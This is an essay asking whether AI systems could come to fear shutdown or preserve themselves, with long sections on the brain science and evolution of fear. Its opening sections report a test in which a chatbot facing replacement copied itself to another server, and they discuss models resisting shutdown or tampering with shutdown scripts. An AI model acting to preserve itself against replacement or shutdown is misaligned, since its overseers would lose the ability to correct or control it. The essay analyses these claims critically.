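# Fear, Self-Preservation and Intentionality: What Evolution Gave Humans and Whether AI Could Have It

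## The argument from evolution and the terms it uses

People fear danger and usually try to stay alive. The standard evolutionary explanation for both is that people descend from animals whose fear kept them alive long enough to breed. An artificial intelligence has no such ancestors, and prominent AI researchers contradict each other on whether one could still come to protect itself, fear shutdown, or want anything at all.

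*Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in *Scientific American* in September 2019, is an influential argument that AI need not develop a drive to dominate or preserve itself. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argue that stories like that of HAL, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew to save itself, confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in primates because intelligence helped an animal rise in its group and reproduce. But Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, another adaptation that does not itself produce a drive to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which has to come from somewhere else. In living things it came from natural selection, which wired survival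 into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems did not go through natural selection, and so "they did not need to evolve a survival instinct." Zador and LeCun also point to other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans do not seek dominance, while the males of both species fight over mates. They conclude that dominance is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence. They still expect AI to bring new weapons and job losses, but with people in command throughout.

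Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks, holds nearly the opposite view. In a lecture in London in July 2025, he described a test in which a chatbot, facing replacement, copied itself to another server. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* quotes his conclusion, "They want to survive like we do," but objects that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs. A month after the lecture, Fortune (2025) reported his prediction that any smart AI will quickly develop the subgoal of staying alive. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises a September 2026 interview in which Hinton warned that an AI will act to secure its own survival so that it can carry out its mission.

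The historian Yuval Noah Harari goes further. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, which the World Economic Forum published as *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that four billion years of evolution show that whatever wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate, and that the last four years show that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive." Zador and LeCun treat the survival instinct as peculiar to things that evolved, whereas Harari expects it of agents in general. Yet he also said in the speech that there was "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything," so the will to survive he has in mind does not include fear.

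### The argument in numbered premises

Zador and LeCun were writing an opinion piece, and they left some of their reasoning for the reader to fill in. In full, the argument from evolution goes like this:

1. Human fear and self-preservation exist because natural selection favoured them.
2. Intelligence alone does not produce them.
3. AI systems have not been through such selection.
4. No other process will give AI systems these motives.

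Therefore AI systems will lack these motives, unless someone builds them in.

Natural selection here means change in a population because heritable differences affect how many copies of themselves individuals leave. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on how far natural selection helps in understanding advanced AI, attributes the argument to "optimists" about AI. It draws an odd consequence from their view, that people might have reason to fear an intelligence that evolved in a distant galaxy but no reason to fear one they made themselves. The essay version of the paper explains premise 2 by saying that two equally smart entities can have entirely different aims, and that a very smart one might have no aims and do nothing.

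Zador and LeCun never quite state premise 4. They observe that AI systems did not *need* to evolve a survival instinct and conclude that they will not have one, which follows only if nothing else could supply it. Natural selection gave a hen's egg its rounded shape. A pebble in a stream has no ancestors and no designer, but it is round too, because water wore it down. Showing that something never went through selection therefore doesn't show that it lacks what selection produces, unless one also rules out other causes.

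Raza (2015), in *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, held that only "a fully Darwinian process of evolution" can give a creature teleological autonomy, his term for having purposes of its own. This claim is stronger than the argument from evolution requires, since it covers every purpose and the argument concerns only fear and self-preservation.

Hinton disputes premise 4 by describing another process, in which an AI system works out that it must survive to reach the goals people gave it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, points to training data instead. Developers train AI on what people have written and said, and people want to stay alive. Russell expects systems that imitate people to end up with the same objectives, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. Both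 objections are compatible with the biology in premise 1.

The "unless" in the conclusion also matters, because an engineer could give a machine a rule for protecting itself. Zador and LeCun quote Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being, as an example of a goal that people might set. Asimov's Third Law, which they do not quote, requires a robot to protect its own existence. HumanProgress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* bases its reassurance on designers' freedom to choose an AI's goals. It argues that a properly designed AI has conditional goals under outside control, so it need not develop ambitions of its own.

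### The argument from intentionality

A separate argument leads to a similar conclusion and doesn't involve evolution. It depends on the philosophers' term *intentionality*, which means being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. The word has little to do with *intention*, which is a commitment to bring something about. A memory of last week's storm has intentionality because it is about the storm, but it involves no intention to do anything.

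The argument from intentionality has two premises. The first is that to want something, a system must have an inner state that is about that thing, so wanting to survive requires a state about one's own survival. The second is that nothing inside an AI system is about anything, except in the sense that ink on paper is about something because readers interpret it that way. If both premises are true, an AI system cannot want anything, including its own survival.

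In public debate the argument usually takes a looser form. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that he would object whenever Mounk's language credited AI systems with "intent that they don't have" or with independent goals. Kaplan means intention in the everyday sense. The philosophical version concerns a more basic capacity, that of having states about the world, without which a system cannot form an intention.

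Either argument could fail without refuting the other. If premise 4 is false and training produces AI systems that reliably resist shutdown, a defender of the argument from intentionality can still say that the systems do not *want* to keep running, because nothing in them is about running or stopping. If AI systems do have states that are about the world, they might have beliefs about chess and a desire to win at it, and still not care whether they keep running. Zador and LeCun allow for this. They ask why "a sentient AI" would want to take over the world, and they assume throughout that an AI can serve whatever goals people set for it. Some philosophers explain aboutness itself by natural selection, which would give the two arguments a common basis, but neither depends on that explanation.

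The conclusions also differ in practical importance. If AI systems have no motive to preserve themselves, there is one less reason to expect them to resist being shut down. But systems that merely cannot *want* to survive, in the philosopher's sense, might still behave exactly as though they did, including by resisting shutdown.

### Goals, drives and behaviour

"Survival instinct," "will to survive" and "subgoal" mean different things, but people in this dispute often switch from one to another. A robot vacuum helps to distinguish them. Peter Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, uses this example in an article that the Romanian outlet Digi24 covered in *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* When the battery runs low, the vacuum returns to its charger, recharges and then resumes cleaning. Marshall observes that nobody panics about this, because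 the behaviour is simple and the designers put it there.

The trip to the charger is *self-preserving behaviour*, meaning behaviour that makes a system's continuation more likely, whatever its cause. A rabbit running from a fox shows it too, and so would an AI model that tampered with the script about to shut it down. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, says that leading models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments. The safest reading is that he means self-preserving behaviour in this sense, which implies nothing about what goes on inside the models. Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* reports the remark and cautions against equating such signs with biological drives.

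A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues only because it helps with another goal. Loosely speaking, a clean floor is the vacuum's final goal and a charged battery is an instrumental one. Strictly speaking, it was the engineers who reasoned that a flat battery would stop the cleaning, and they wrote a rule to prevent this. A more capable machine might do that reasoning itself. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the site If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an AI steering a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI doesn't need a human-style survival instinct to keep the robot out of the path of a truck, because the robot can't fetch the coffee if it is destroyed.

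A *survival drive* is a standing motive to go on existing that does not depend on the task at hand. The robot vacuum has no such motive. It does not resist when its owner switches it off, even with half the floor still dirty. A vacuum with a survival drive would try to avoid being switched off even when it had no floor left to clean.

Zador and LeCun deny that AI would have a survival drive, which they call an instinct, while Hinton usually predicts an instrumental goal. When *Quanta Magazine* asked him whether Anthropic's model Claude has a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. He could be right about that while Zador and LeCun are right about instincts. But "They want to survive like we do" and Harari's description of survival as the most fundamental goal of any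 agent, which Marshall quotes, both sound like claims about the survival drive that Zador and LeCun deny.

Premise 4 is ambiguous in the same way. If "these motives" means only a survival drive, Hinton's subgoal is not a counterexample to the premise, but the conclusion is modest, since an AI could still resist shutdown for the sake of its task. If the phrase covers every motive for self-preservation, the conclusion is the comforting one that readers of *Don’t Fear the Terminator* probably took away, but premise 4 must also rule out instrumental goals.

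"Fear" can mean either a fear state or the feeling of fear, and the vacuum preserves itself without either. A *fear state* is a state of brain and body that is triggered by threat and organises defence. A creature may or may not feel it. The *feeling of fear* is the conscious experience of being afraid.

### How developers make a language model

Most of the AI systems in this dispute are *language models*, neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to act as an assistant or agent. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Hinton explained that a computer simulates neurons with connections between them, and that learning consists in making some connections stronger and others weaker. In *pretraining*, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of mostly human-written text. After each round of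 predictions, a procedure slightly adjusts the connection strengths to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting network can continue almost any sort of text in almost any voice, and *post-training* narrows that range. Developers train the network on examples of good answers and use *reinforcement learning*, in which the network produces many attempts at a task, people or programs score them, and the training procedure adjusts the connections to make high-scoring attempts more likely. These stages also produce a *character*, the assistant personality that the model presents to users, such as Anthropic's Claude. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to tools. When the model outputs a command to search the web or run code, ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the text in front of the model. The model then produces its next step, and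 the process repeats until the task ends.

One network can run in many of these loops at once. Kaplan insists that the thousand or so agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test of July 2026 were the same program working in parallel on different problems. Stopping one of them does not change the network. So "continuation," for a language model, might mean that a particular run goes on, that the network stays in use, or that the character survives into the next version. A model could act to protect one of these at the expense of another.

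This way of making AI also complicates the phrase "unless someone builds them in." The vacuum's engineers wrote its recharging rule as a line of code. A language model's developers choose the text, the examples and the scoring, but the training procedure sets the connection strengths, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. Russell dates the field's turn to imitating people to around 2020, just after Zador and LeCun published. For the argument from evolution to apply to such systems, "builds them in" has to mean that someone did it on purpose. If it also covered whatever training produces unintentionally, the exception could include the processes that premise 4 rules out.

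## What fear is and how it works in the brain

The argument from evolution starts from human fear. Neuroscientists disagree about what fear is, but much less about what happens in the brain and body of a frightened animal, so this section begins there.

### From threat to response

When a hiker nearly steps on a snake, signals from her eyes pass through the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, to the visual cortex and then to the amygdala, an almond-shaped structure deep in each side of the brain. In *The Biology of Fear* (2013), the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs describes the basolateral part of the amygdala as receiving most of this information and the central nucleus as the main source of the amygdala's output.

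The central nucleus sends signals to the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Within seconds, the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, acts through the autonomic nerves to speed up the heart and make the adrenal glands release adrenaline. It also starts a slower chain of hormones that ends with the same glands releasing cortisol, which helps keep the body supplied with fuel if the danger lasts. In the brainstem, a column of neurons called the periaqueductal gray (PAG) organises movement. Activity in its lower part produces freezing, so the hiker stops dead, while activity in its upper part produces active escape, so she leaps backwards. Meanwhile, other brainstem neurons release norepinephrine across much of the brain, and she starts scanning the path for more snakes and forgets what she was saying.

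The process is less one-directional than this description suggests. The PAG also sends signals back up to the amygdala, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, can weaken the response when what looked like a snake turns out to be a hose.

Researchers worked out much of the circuit in rats. LeDoux (2022) recalls in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that a funder turned down his first proposal because emotion was "not a neuroscientific topic," and that he got funding by presenting the work as research on learning. He used Pavlovian conditioning, in which a rat usually hears a tone and then gets a foot shock, and soon freezes at the tone alone. LeDoux and others found that sensory signals arrive in the lateral nucleus of the amygdala, that connections there change as the rat learns, and that output from the central nucleus drives the response.

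This work made the amygdala famous as the brain's "fear centre," a label LeDoux has spent years arguing against. In brain scans, the human amygdala also responds to sexual images and to people's favourite music. In rodents, pain, predators and aggressive members of the same species activate partly different groups of neurons in the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the PAG.

### How the response changes as the threat comes closer

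Freezing works well against a hawk that has not noticed its prey and badly against one that is already diving. In 1988 the psychologists Fanselow and Lester proposed that an animal's defences depend on how imminent the threat is, and they divided the approach of a predator into stages. Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015), in *The ecology of human fear*, describe four:

- In the preferred phase, the animal is somewhere safe, such as its nest.
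- In the pre-encounter phase, it has gone out to forage. Predators are possible but none is in sight, and the animal becomes more vigilant.
- In the post-encounter phase, it has detected a predator that may not have detected it. A rat typically freezes.
- In the circa-strike phase, the predator attacks. The animal runs, or fights if it cannot get away.

A formula from the ecologists Lima and Dill helps show why an animal needs more than one defence. The probability that a predator kills the animal over some period is 1 − exp(−αdT), where α is the rate at which the animal meets predators, d is the probability that a meeting ends in its death, and T is the time it spends exposed. An animal that meets a predator once in ten hours of foraging, and dies in one meeting out of ten, has about a 5 percent chance of being killed in five hours of foraging. It can reduce T by staying in the nest, but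 once a predator is near, it can only reduce d, first by avoiding notice and then by escaping.

The distance at which a rat switches from freezing to escape varies with experience and breeding. According to Adolphs, laboratory-reared rats switch when an experimenter comes within 1 to 1.5 metres, while rats trapped in the wild switch at an average of 2.5 metres.

People show a similar shift. For *When Fear Is Near* (2007), Mobbs, Petrovic and colleagues scanned volunteers' brains while a virtual predator chased them through a maze. If it caught them, they got a real electric shock. While the predator was far off, the scans showed activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in assessing risk. As it closed in, activity shifted to the PAG, especially when the volunteers expected a lot of pain. The more active the PAG was, the more dread they reported. *Intersect between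 brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* describes a follow-up in which volunteers made more steering errors when capture was imminent, and so got caught. They also reported the most panic at these moments.

In another experiment, volunteers lay in the scanner and watched on video as a tarantula moved closer to or farther from one of their feet. The bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region close to the amygdala, responded to whether the spider was approaching or retreating rather than to its distance.

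In Neuroscience News' *Brain Has Separate ‘Fear Circuits’ for Dealing with Immediate and Distant Threats*, Mobbs compares the two systems to a seesaw, with activity in one falling as activity in the other rises. Adolphs is wary of such a clean split because loops through the front of the brain can be very fast. He thinks it more likely that the lower structures take part in every response and the forebrain adds more when there is time.

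### Anxiety, pain, startle and the fear of death

Anxiety is most easily confused with fear. Researchers usually treat fear as a short-lived response to a present threat, and anxiety as a longer state of preparing for a possible one. On the imminence scale, anxiety corresponds to foraging before any predator has been seen, fear to having spotted one, and panic to being under attack. Some researchers have tried to attribute fear to the central nucleus and anxiety to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, but the two regions are so densely connected that this division is hard to defend.

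Unlike pain, which is a response to harm, fear mostly concerns harm that has not happened yet. Fear can also reduce sensitivity to pain, as it does in rodents. This helps an injured animal keep running.

Startle is the reflex that makes people blink and jerk at a loud bang. It is over in a fraction of a second. Fear can make it larger, so experimenters often measure startle as a sign of fear. But a person can jump at a slamming door without being afraid.

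The fear of death requires an idea of one's own death, but a rat can freeze at a tone and defend its life effectively for years without one. People can become afraid merely by thinking about a threat. LeDoux gives the example of someone trapped on a mountain top without food or shelter, whose hunger and falling body temperature lead to a fear of dying. He also lists job insecurity and political instability, which have little to do with predators, among the things that people fear.

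### Rival definitions

When Mobbs asked six researchers to define fear for *Viewpoints* (2019), LeDoux answered that it is the conscious awareness of being in harm's way. The amygdala and its connections form what he calls a *defensive survival circuit*, which detects threats and produces defensive behaviour without requiring consciousness. The feeling of fear comes from circuits in the cortex, which combine the sight of the threat with memories, knowledge of danger and signals from the body. On this view, when a hiker leaps away from a snake, the snake causes both her leap and her fear, but the fear does not cause the leap.

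LeDoux's main evidence comes from cases where the defensive response occurs without any reported fear. If experimenters flash a threatening picture too briefly for people to notice it, the amygdala becomes more active and the body responds, but people report no fear, even when pressed. The same happens in patients with blindsight, who react to things they are not aware of seeing.

Adolphs defines fear by its causes and effects, as whatever state links threats to flexible defensive behaviour. The feeling and the running away are both evidence of that state, but neither is the state itself, and a paralysed person can still be in it. The definition can look circular, since fear is the state that threats cause and a threat is whatever causes fear. Adolphs replies that the definition also depends on behaviour, and that certain situations and behaviours reliably go together, in animals as well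 as people.

Jaak Panksepp held that old circuits beneath the cortex, including the PAG, produce both the feeling of fear and the behaviour, in rats and humans alike. *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”* explains that he inferred this partly from the circuits' role in rats' defensive behaviour. LeDoux objects that such behaviour can occur without feeling, so it cannot show what a rat feels. Human evidence supports Panksepp's view better, since people feel panic when their upper PAG is electrically stimulated, according to *Human threat circuits*. But these people also have a working cortex, and the stimulation may cause the panic through it.

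Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, denies that fear has its own circuit. In her theory, the brain constantly predicts what is about to happen in the body and the world, and draws on past experience to make sense of the signals it receives. A pounding heart can be part of fear on a cliff or excitement on a fairground ride. Instances of fear share a purpose, usually protection, but not necessarily a behaviour, since people sometimes laugh or fall asleep when threatened. Brain scans have not settled whether fear has its own circuit. Adolphs cites a meta-analysis of 91 studies that found no focused network for fear and another, of 30 studies, that found one. He suspects that scanners are too coarse, because neurons with different functions are intermingled in the same few cubic millimetres.

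Researchers would describe the rat that freezes at a tone in different ways. Adolphs would call it afraid if the tone put it in a state with the right causes and effects, and Panksepp would say that it also feels afraid. LeDoux would say that its defensive circuit is active and that science cannot measure what, if anything, it experiences. Barrett would not call it afraid just because it froze, since she would also need to know whether its brain produced the freezing for protection. Some of this is a dispute over the word "fear", since Adolphs and LeDoux could agree on every fact about the rat and still disagree on whether the word applies. But LeDoux and Panksepp disagree about a fact, namely which parts of the brain produce the feeling.

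### The woman without an amygdala

A woman known in the literature as S.M. lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her when she was 44, in a study published as *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011).

Researchers first took S.M. to an exotic pet shop. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. In the shop she held a snake for over three minutes, stroked its scales and touched its tongue, and asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger and more dangerous ones. Someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. At a haunted house in a former sanatorium, she led a group of five women, all strangers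 to her, down the dark corridors. The others screamed at the actors in monster costumes, while S.M. laughed and poked one actor in the head, which frightened the actor. She said she was excited but rated her fear at 0 throughout. Ten frightening film clips also produced little or no fear, while clips chosen for other emotions made her laugh or cry out in disgust.

The researchers also gave her an electronic diary that prompted her to record her emotions three times a day for three months. Over 156 entries, her ratings for "afraid" and "scared" stayed at the bottom of the scale. Of the 50 terms she rated, "fearless" got the highest average. People had held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she had nearly died in an act of domestic violence, so a lack of danger in her life doesn't explain these ratings.

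Feinstein and colleagues concluded that S.M. could see a threat and still had the brainstem machinery to respond to it, but that the link between the two was missing. Seeing a threat therefore did not trigger the fear state, and without that state she felt no fear. They also suggested that signals of danger from inside the body might reach the brainstem without passing through the amygdala.

Two years later, Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013), in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, tested this with carbon dioxide. S.M., identical twins with the same kind of damage, and 12 healthy people each took a deep breath of air containing 35 percent of the gas, which produces a brief sensation of suffocating. John Wemmie, the senior author, had found that the amygdala of mice detects carbon dioxide directly, so he expected the patients to stay calm. Instead, all three panicked.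 *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala* (Jarrett, 2013) recounts that S.M. groped at the mask and cried for help, and afterwards called the feeling the "number one, worst" of her life. The patients said they had been afraid of suffocating and dying, according to Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013). They panicked again when the team repeated the test, but ordinary air had no effect.

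Only 3 of the 12 healthy people panicked. But University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that many of the 12 had begun to sweat, and their hearts had sped up, before they inhaled. The patients could panic at suffocation, but they showed no such anticipation of it.

The three patients in this study show that people can feel fear without an amygdala, and even one clear case would have been enough. The evidence is much weaker for the researchers' further suggestion that a healthy amygdala holds panic in check. If the patients were no more prone to panic than anyone else, there would still be about a 4 percent chance that all three would be among the six people who panicked, and two of the three were twins. Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues later injected the twins with a drug similar to adrenaline (*Panic Anxiety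 in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, 2016). Both became anxious but only one panicked, as did 4 of 15 healthy people. S.M. may also be unusual in how little she fears the outside world. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* cites another patient with amygdala damage who expresses a normal range of emotion.

All the rival definitions can accommodate these results, though some fit them better than others. LeDoux can point out that S.M. had the conscious feeling without the structure that people took to be its source. Her behaviour in the pet shop is harder for him to explain. She knew that the snakes were dangerous, and she said that most people would find the films scary, yet this knowledge did not make her afraid. Panksepp's account fits the panic well because the circuits below the amygdala were intact, but her cortex was intact too. Barrett can say that S.M. interpreted her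 arousal as excitement in the haunted house and as panic under the mask, but Barrett's theory could have accommodated almost any other result too. In Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear*, Adolphs takes the case as evidence that fear of snakes and fear of suffocation depend on different circuits. Both still count as fear on his definition, because each links a threat to defence.

### A checklist for fear states

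Adolphs's definition is the easiest to apply beyond humans, since it mentions no particular part of the brain and doesn't depend on anyone reporting a feeling. But he thinks it would be nonsensical to attribute fear to a species from another planet without knowing a lot about its environment and how it evolved, because evolution makes "threat" and "defence" natural categories. Applying the definition to a machine therefore requires first saying what would count as a threat to it and as a defence. Five marks, drawn mostly from Adolphs, then help to identify a fear state, though they don't show whether the system feels anything.

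1. A threat triggers it. The smell of a fox does this to a ground squirrel. A robot vacuum passes this test if a low battery counts as a threat.
2. It persists after the trigger has gone. The hiker is still jumpy ten minutes down the path, whereas the vacuum recharges and carries on as before.
3. It scales with the threat. Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007), in *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, gave 64 healthy people air with 0, 9, 17.5 and 35 percent carbon dioxide, and their panic-like feelings grew with the dose.
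4. It affects many behaviours at once. Fear changes attention, memory, heart rate, appetite and willingness to take risks. A low battery changes only where the vacuum goes.
5. It is open to learning. A rat can learn to freeze at a tone after a single shock, but a simple vacuum that fell down the stairs yesterday will head straight for them again today.

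## How natural selection produced fear

In his Davos speech, Harari appealed to four billion years of evolution. Life is probably about that old, but most of what people mean by fear evolved much later. Premise 1 of the argument from evolution, that fear exists because natural selection favoured it, therefore covers several developments from very different times.

### When the parts of fear evolved

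Behaviour rarely leaves fossils, so biologists can date it only roughly, mostly by comparing living species. If two groups inherited a trait from a common ancestor, the trait is at least as old as that ancestor.

| Part of fear | Approximate age | Living examples |
|---|---|---|
| Moving away from harm | Probably more than 3 billion years | Bacteria that swim away from toxic chemicals |
| Nervous systems | About 600 million years | Jellyfish, worms, insects |
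| Vertebrate defensive circuits | About 500 million years | Lampreys, fish, mammals |
| Fears that need language and foresight | Probably a few hundred thousand years | People |

Many bacteria swim in short straight runs and then tumble, which points them in a random new direction. When the concentration of a harmful chemical rises, they tumble sooner, so on average they drift away from it. This behaviour is self-preserving, and something like it may be nearly as old as life. But a bacterium has no neurons, and its swimming response would meet few of the criteria on the checklist for fear states, because it changes only how the cell moves and fades within seconds or minutes.

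A nervous system lets one signal quickly change what a whole body does, and the change can outlast the signal. When a shadow passes over fruit flies several times, they run and jump and take a while to calm down. Flies and people last shared an ancestor well over 500 million years ago. Nobody knows whether that ancestor already had something like a fear state or such states evolved more than once.

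All vertebrates have a hypothalamus and a midbrain that help organise defence, so a hiker who freezes at the sight of a snake is using a very old system. Selection has since modified it for particular dangers. Randolph Nesse argues in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* that the various kinds of anxiety have only partly diverged from a common precursor. That would fit the case of S.M., who feared suffocation but not snakes.

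The most recent fears are of things nobody can see, such as hell, losing a job or a disease that might develop in ten years. Most of them require language, or at least the ability to imagine a distant future. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and researchers disagree about when language began.

The age of the *feeling* of fear depends on whether it requires the cortex, and LeDoux and Panksepp disagree about that. If it does, as LeDoux holds, the feeling evolved long after living things began to detect danger. If it doesn't, the feeling is at least as old as the mammals. On either view, living things have avoided damage for billions of years, and bacteria do so without fear.

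### Why most alarms should be false

Some defences, such as skin, are always in place, but animals keep others in reserve because they take a lot of resources. Nesse gives the example of water fleas, which grow sharp protective helmets only if they encounter chemicals associated with predators early in life. Running away also uses energy, and it interrupts feeding, so an animal that ran from every sound would starve. But animals have to run at least sometimes before they are certain of danger, or they will eventually be eaten.

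*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives a rule for when an animal should flee. Suppose that an animal loses C whenever it flees, whether or not a predator is there, and loses L if it is caught. Suppose also that fleeing gives complete protection. If the probability that a predator is there is p, an animal that stays loses pL on average, so it does better to flee when C < pL, or p > C/L.

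Suppose an animal loses C = 1 by fleeing and L = 200 by being caught, in some unit that reflects how many offspring it can expect to leave. Fleeing is then better whenever the chance of a predator is above 1/200, or 0.5 percent. Now say 1,000 animals each hear a rustle in the grass that has a 2 percent chance of being a predator. If they all flee, they lose 1,000 units in total. If they all stay, about 20 are caught and the total loss is 4,000. Fleeing is much better, even though about 980 of the animals that flee are running from nothing.

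When a rustle has exactly a 0.5 percent chance of being a predator, fleeing and staying put are equally good on average, and 199 out of 200 flights are false alarms. That proportion holds only at this threshold, though Nesse applies this sort of figure to an animal's responses in general. Animals also run from much clearer signs of danger, such as the sight of a lion, so the overall share of false alarms is lower. It is still more than half unless animals mostly run from signs that make a predator more likely than not. The principle is named after smoke detectors, whose false alarms over burnt toast people tolerate because missing a fire would be much worse. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he "could not at first believe" his own calculations.

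By the same reasoning, an animal should be less jumpy when fleeing offers less protection. If fleeing prevents only half of the expected loss, the threshold in the example doubles to 1 percent. An animal with sharper senses can also be less jumpy, because if it can tell a lion from the wind, it can safely ignore the wind. In a model in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, how far an animal should lean towards running depends on the difference between the losses from a miss and from a false alarm, while how much it should invest in telling danger from noise depends on their sum.

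Responding to a threat is much more dangerous for honeybees, because a bee that stings a mammal usually dies. *Honeybee communication during collective defence is shaped by predation* simulated colonies that learned when to sting. When disturbances were more often harmless, the simulated bees were less likely to sting at first, but they still attacked readily once other bees had released enough alarm pheromone.

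If a high rate of false alarms is normal, it should also be possible to have too few. Marks and Nesse (1994) suggested in *Fear and Fitness* that some people might have a disorder of too little anxiety. S.M. may be an example, since other people had often threatened her life, but a single case isn't enough to show that her fearlessness was the cause.

### Fear of snakes and fear of flowers

The calculation shows what would benefit an animal, but not how any animal came to be the way it is. With a little ingenuity, one can think of an advantage for almost any trait, and critics call many evolutionary explanations of behaviour "just-so stories," after Rudyard Kipling's tales about how the camel got his hump and the leopard his spots.

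Phobias of snakes are common and phobias of electrical outlets are rare, although outlets probably hurt more people in a modern city. One explanation is that snakes killed our ancestors for millions of years. Another is that children hear frightening stories about snakes. To tell the two apart, researchers need subjects who have never heard anything about snakes.

Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, used 22 laboratory-raised monkeys. At first, the monkeys calmly reached over a toy snake or silk flowers to get a treat. Then, in 12 sessions, they watched videos of another monkey that appeared terrified. Cook and Mineka had filmed this monkey reacting to a live snake and a large toy one, then edited the footage so that half of the viewers saw it recoil from a toy snake and the other half saw the same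 reaction to flowers.

After the videos, the monkeys that had seen the snake version took much longer to reach over a toy snake and showed more signs of distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage. Those that had seen the flower version still reached over flowers without hesitation. A second experiment, with 20 other monkeys, showed the same difference between a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. In earlier work, monkeys had learned to use flowers on a screen as a signal for food about as quickly as they learned to use snakes, so the flowers were not simply hard to learn about.

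These monkeys had no folklore, so human stories about snakes cannot explain the difference. They seem to have inherited a readiness to learn the fear rather than the fear itself, because they were calm around toy snakes until they saw another monkey panic. But the groups were small, and some results in a second test setting fell just short of statistical significance. The monkey in the film had also been looking at a snake when it was recorded, so its movements may have made more sense to the viewers when a snake was on the screen.

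Experiments on people give weaker support. Starting in the 1970s, Arne Öhman and his colleagues showed volunteers pictures of snakes and spiders, or of flowers and mushrooms, and gave them electric shocks along with some of the pictures. They measured fear by how much the volunteers' skin sweated. After the shocks stopped, the response to snakes and spiders faded more slowly than the response to flowers and mushrooms. In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Öhman and Mineka (2001) used this work and the monkey experiments to argue that evolution had produced a "fear module" centred on the amygdala. They proposed that this module responds most readily to ancient threats, works automatically and is hard to influence by reasoning.

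Later experiments often failed to find the effect. In a 2018 review by Åhs et al., only 10 of 27 tests gave a statistically significant result. Del Giudice objects in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness* that counting significant results is misleading if most of the studies were too small to detect the effect. His reanalysis suggests that the effect is real but much smaller than the first experiments indicated. Without the studies from Öhman's group, it accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in responses. A reliable test would need between 100 and 230 volunteers, depending on the assumptions, and the typical study had 54. Del Giudice concludes that the effect may be too weak to explain phobias but still matters for theories of fear.

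The evidence also gives little support to the idea that these fears are hard to change by reasoning. When experimenters tell volunteers that there will be no more shocks, learned fear of snakes and spiders drops about as much as learned fear of guns. However, Neuroscience News' *Evolution of Fear* describes a study in which people had more frequent and stronger skin responses to snakes and heights than to firearms or disease. As Cook and Mineka pointed out in 1989, all such studies share the problem that their volunteers have heard about snakes all their lives.

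### Fears that people learn from each other

Some researchers go further and argue that people learn most of their fears from their culture. Even the monkey experiments partly support this view, because the monkeys learned by watching one another. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes an earlier study by Mineka in which five out of six young monkeys became afraid of snakes after watching their parents react to them. But according to *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*, monkeys that first watched a calm companion with a snake learned little or no fear when they later saw a frightened monkey.

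Animals can also pass on fears of things that are new to their species. Researchers wore distinctive masks while trapping and banding crows, and the crows' young learned from their parents to treat people in those masks as dangerous. *What can other animals tell us about human social cognition* uses this case to show that animals can learn from others which specific things to fear, not just general alarm.

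So the cultural view is probably right about much of what people fear, and certainly about hell and losing a job. But it does not replace the evolutionary explanation, because culture can only teach fear to an animal that is able to learn it. A child who becomes afraid of dogs by watching her mother must already find her mother's frightened face alarming, and must have circuits that can connect dogs with defensive responses. Natural selection can explain these capacities without explaining each fear that people acquire through them. Premise 1 depends only on the explanation of the capacities, so it would still hold even if fear of snakes turned out to be entirely cultural.

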